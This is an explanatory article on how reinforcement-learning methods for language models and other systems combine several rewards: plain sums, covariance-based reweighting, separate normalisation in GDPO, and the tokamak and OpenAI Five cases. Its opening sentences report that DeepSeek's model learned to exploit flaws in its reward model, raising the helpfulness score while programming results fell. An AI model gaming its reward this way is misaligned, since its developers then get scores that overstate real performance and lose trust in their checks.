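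DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. When it used them for longer, the helpfulness score kept rising while results on programming contests fell, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA also trains on human preferences in a later stage. It first trains jointly on all tasks with checkable answers, which helps prevent the model from getting worse at some of them.

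DeepSeek's report shows that a plain sum of rewards can train a strong model. DeepSeek did not train the same model with a method that keeps the rewards separate, so evidence on how the two approaches compare comes from controlled studies of smaller models.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) study cross-objective interference, in which some objectives improve during training while others get worse. In their main test, models solve mathematics problems and earn rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

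| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% |
| Clarity only | 13.4% |
| Conciseness only | 0.0% |
| Sum of all three | 35.9% |

Training on the sum of the three rewards raised accuracy to about 50%, and accuracy then fell 14 points. Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, but accuracy fell only 6 points from its peak when it was the only reward, so most of the 14-point drop came from training on the three objectives together.

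Lu and Jiang derive a formula for how one small training step changes an objective. The change is roughly the step size times the covariance between that objective's reward and the total reward, measured over the model's own answers to a question. If answers with higher total rewards tend to be less accurate, the step lowers accuracy.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct but long and muddled, with rewards of (1, 0, 0) for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The other half are wrong but short and clear, with rewards of (0, 1, 1). The totals are 1 and 2, and the covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.25. In Lu and Jiang's idealised step, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × total), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With η = 1, the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 27%, while the average total rises from 1.5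 to 1.73.

A correct, short and clear answer would score 3, so the sum ranks the answers sensibly, but the model never produces the best one. This is an exploration problem, and it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that weighted sums miss parts of a non-convex front. Raising the weight on accuracy above 2 would also help, since it makes the covariance positive.

The formula fits some of the data. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of the training prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 while compliance with the stated constraints rose by 0.19. In the mathematics test, however, accuracy dropped by 14 points even though it had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang note that the formula describes a single step and cannot predict where training ends. They suggest that training may also stall when the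 model assigns very little probability to the best answer.

The study then tested whether other scalarisation methods avoid the problem, running nine known methods and one new one on three small models. The nine included the plain sum, a smooth Chebyshev formula and four methods that combine the gradients of the objectives. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, always at the expense of accuracy, and 18 of those 19 runs used one of two versions of Qwen2.5. The clearest evidence against the plain sum comes from the newer Qwen3-1.7B, where it was the only method with interference. It lowered accuracy by 20 points on that model, while most other methods improved all three objectives.

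On other tasks, the plain sum sometimes performed badly. In one summarisation test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the article, which is easier for such a short text, but their coverage of its content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. In a programming test, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. The plain sum worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy and clarity both rose, and final accuracy was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.0% of Lu and Jiang's own method.

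### Changing the weights during training

That method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever the covariance between its reward and the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 43.5%, compared with 35.8% under the plain sum, but its conciseness score was 0.859 instead of 0.959. Accuracy had 74% of the total weight by the end of training. With equal weights, accuracy and conciseness add up to 1.317 for the plain sum and 1.294 for COVER, and clarity was close to its maximum under both. COVER thus traded some conciseness for accuracy, which more users would probably prefer, but it did not raise the original total. It did better on Qwen3-1.7B, where it lost only 4 points of accuracy and the plain sum lost 20.

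Putting more weight on one objective doesn't always help. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, adds rewards for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to another safety reward. Equal weights on the three gave the best results on two safety tests, and ratios such as 1:4:1 made training unstable.

Lu, Wang and colleagues' first method multiplies the whole reward by a changing factor. They also propose a method that changes the individual weights. It computes a gradient for each objective and compares it with the sum of all the gradients. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a direction that helps the others. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the weight on conciseness soon dropped from a third to about 0.2, because answers quickly became short. Most of that weight moved to accuracy, which improved more slowly.

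The next table compares this method against fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for conciseness and clarity. Each cell gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the undominated versions of the model saved during training. REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler relatives of PPO, and GRPO is the algorithm DeepSeek used. The last column comes from Lu, Wang and colleagues' test of their first method.

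| Algorithm | Changing weights | Fixed weights, same experiment | Fixed weights, other experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.7%, 650, 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 77.8%, 676, 0.985 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 83.0%, 565, 0.967 |

In the same experiment, changing the weights gave shorter and clearer answers with all three algorithms, though fixed weights were one point more accurate with RLOO. Fixed weights did much better in the other experiment, which used a different learning-rate schedule and kept the usual limit on the size of each policy change. There they nearly matched the changing weights with GRPO and produced more accurate, shorter answers with RLOO. With REINFORCE, their answers were 2.4 points less accurate but about half as long. The training settings mattered at least as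 much as the weighting, as in the multi-task experiments where a well-tuned plain sum matched special optimisers.

Lu, Wang and colleagues also found that changing the weights did little to help some models. With Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that such models lack the capacity to improve on both objectives, which no choice of weights would fix.

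PAMA, the method in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), is more cautious. It uses an action's advantage on each objective, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected, and sets negative advantages to zero. It then chooses weights that bring the weighted average as close to zero as possible. For a single action, this average equals the smallest advantage after negative values are set to zero. Advantages of 2 and 0.5 give 0.5, whereas equal weights would give 1.25. Advantages of 2 and −1 give 0. Training therefore reinforces an action only if it is better than expected on every objective.

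He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum on three models. GPT-2 wrote film reviews that should be positive and long, GPT-2 XL wrote text that should be funny and long, and LLaMA-2 7B gave answers that should be harmless and long. PAMA had the better training curves. In the GPT-2 XL test, the weighted sum made the text longer but hardly funnier.

The improvement did not carry over to mathematics. Lu, Wang and colleagues wrote their own implementation of PAMA because its code was not public. It reached 34% to 38% accuracy, while every fixed-weight baseline exceeded 75%. Lu and Jiang's version also failed to learn. Mistakes in the new code could explain these results, but so could the rule itself. If every answer to a question earns the same reward on one objective, the advantage on that objective is zero, so the smallest advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the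 question.

### What summing first removes

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek-R1. It computes the learning signal for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It doesn't train a separate network to estimate how good an answer should be.

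Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that summing the rewards before normalizing them loses information. For example, with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the totals might be 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives signals of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and standard deviation both double and the signals stay the same, so an answer that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets only one.

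Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results.

| Rewards of the two answers | Totals | Signals, summed first | Signals, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A final step rescales the signals over the whole batch of questions, so that they don't grow as designers add rewards.

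*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves a general version of the claim. When rewards are summed first, the signal depends only on the weighted totals, so answers with equal totals are indistinguishable. This part of the loss is harmless for a user whose utility is the weighted sum, because equal totals are equally good for that user. The second row of the table shows a loss that matters even to that user, who values a total of 2 twice as much as a total of 1.

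Normalising each reward separately changes the effective weights, as MOMAland's normalising wrapper does, and here the divisor is a standard deviation that varies from question to question. In a group of 16 answers, a reward that only one answer earns has a standard deviation of 0.24, and a reward that half of them earn has one of 0.5, so the rare reward counts about twice as much per point.

GDPO also distinguishes less than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, three answers have first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1), so each answer's total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three a signal of zero, because the second reward is always one minus the first and the two normalised rewards cancel. Liu and colleagues state that the signals are non-zero.

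### Tests of separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must call software functions correctly and in the right format. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same base models and a newer version of the benchmark.

| Study | Model size | Summed first | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 32.8% |
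| Liu and colleagues | 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| He and colleagues | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |

Separate normalisation scored one to three points higher in three of the four comparisons. A simpler remedy, omitting the division by the standard deviation, also produces different signals for totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2), but with it the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format.

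He and colleagues explain that normalising each reward separately can do harm because, once a model has nearly mastered an objective, the remaining differences between its answers are mostly noise. In their example, normalisation turns random differences of 0.05 into signals of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from an objective the model is still learning. If the rewards are summed first, noise in one with a large range can hide a small but real improvement in another.

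The remedy from He and colleagues, SAW, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward counts for less as the model masters it. SAW raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 35.6% to 36.6% when the rewards were normalised separately, and from 36.3% to 36.4% when they were summed first. Each score is an average of four evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

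The mathematics test in *GDPO* involves a sharper conflict. The models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Three models and five benchmarks give fifteen comparisons. Separate normalisation produced fewer overlong answers in all of them. It had higher accuracy in ten, the plain sum had higher accuracy in four, and one was a tie. The largest gap was on AIME with the smallest model:

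| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| Summed first | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| Normalised separately | 29.4% | 6.5% |

In the four comparisons where the plain sum did better, its lead was less than one point. On programming tasks with three rewards (for passing tests, brevity and running without errors), the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but separate normalisation led to fewer errors and fewer overlong programs.

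In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image model only on faithfulness to the prompt lowered its human preference score, and training it only on human preference made it less faithful. Training on both with GDPO improved both scores, and it raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did.

### Making correctness come first

Liu and colleagues found that a reward's weight often fails to reflect how much its objective matters. When they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed under either normalisation method, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. Length is much easier to learn than correctness, so the models learned it first whatever its weight.

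Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, a long correct answer scores 1 and a short correct answer scores 2. Applying the same rule to clarity would make training favour correct answers again in the earlier example of short, clear and wrong answers. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME and the share of its answers that were over the limit.

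| | Length reward for all short answers | Length reward for correct short answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Summed first | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% |
| Normalised separately | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |

Before this training, the model was 55.4% accurate and exceeded the length limit on 85.6% of its answers, so the conditional reward with separate normalisation was the only combination that improved both figures. It also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily produced more long answers.

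The conditional reward includes the product of the two original rewards, so it is no longer a weighted sum of them. Because the formula applies to a complete answer, it avoids the usual difficulty of adding up non-linear scores step by step, and training maximises average utility.

The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) cover four attempts to normalise each reward separately. None beat a single reward that counts secondary goals only for correct answers, but one attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against separate normalisation. The recommendation that followed, to make secondary rewards depend on correctness, does agree with Liu and colleagues' results.

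### One controller for nineteen magnetic coils

A well-known example from physical control uses both reductions together. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network in a simulator to run a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. Engineers usually use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. The network instead set the voltages of all 19 control coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second.

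The task suits a single controller because every coil affects the whole plasma, all the measurements reach one computer, and no coil has an owner with different goals. The number of joint actions is not a problem either, because the network only has to output 19 numbers.

The reward covers several targets, such as the plasma's current and the shape of its boundary. Degrave and colleagues first converted each error into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores with functions that can give the worst ones extra influence. A smooth minimum is one such function:

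score = Σ xᵢ exp(−5xᵢ) / Σ exp(−5xᵢ)

The formula combines scores of 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.6, but scores of 0.9 and 0.3 into only 0.33. An equally weighted average would give 0.6 for both pairs. The formula applies at every step, which makes sense for a plasma because a good shape at one moment can't make up for touching the wall at the next.

The controller held plasmas in a range of shapes on the real machine, including two separate plasmas at once, so one network and one reward number can handle a difficult physical task. The experiment did not include separate learning agents for the coils or a method that finds a set of trade-offs, so it can't show whether either would have done better. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) kept the same basic design in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, but improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% and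 cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Only winning matters in the end, but a game lasts about 45 minutes, so a reward for winning alone arrives very late. The designers therefore added many smaller rewards with weights they set by hand. For example, winning added 5 points and a hero's death subtracted 1.

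Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Each copy chose only its own hero's actions, but all five received nearly the same information about the game. The copies therefore acted much like separate agents, with observations close to those of a single controller.

A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

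Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing.

| Team spirit | Reward of the first hero | Reward of each other hero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 10, so the setting changes who gets credit but not the team's goal. OpenAI started with a low value and raised it during training. Early on, an individual reward makes it easier for a hero to learn which of its own actions worked. Later, full sharing removes the incentive to take gold or kills that would help the team more if a teammate got them. The lazy agent and the two piano-playing hands involve the same tradeoff between clear credit and a common goal.

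In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and it then won more than 99% of about 7,000 public games. These results show that hand-set weights and a shared reward can support coordination at a very high level. They don't show how much either contributed, because the system also had an enormous amount of practice and nobody trained a version with separate objectives at the same scale.

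PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used, later became a standard choice for teams of agents. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that it often matched or beat more specialised methods on common cooperative tasks, using far less computing power than OpenAI had.
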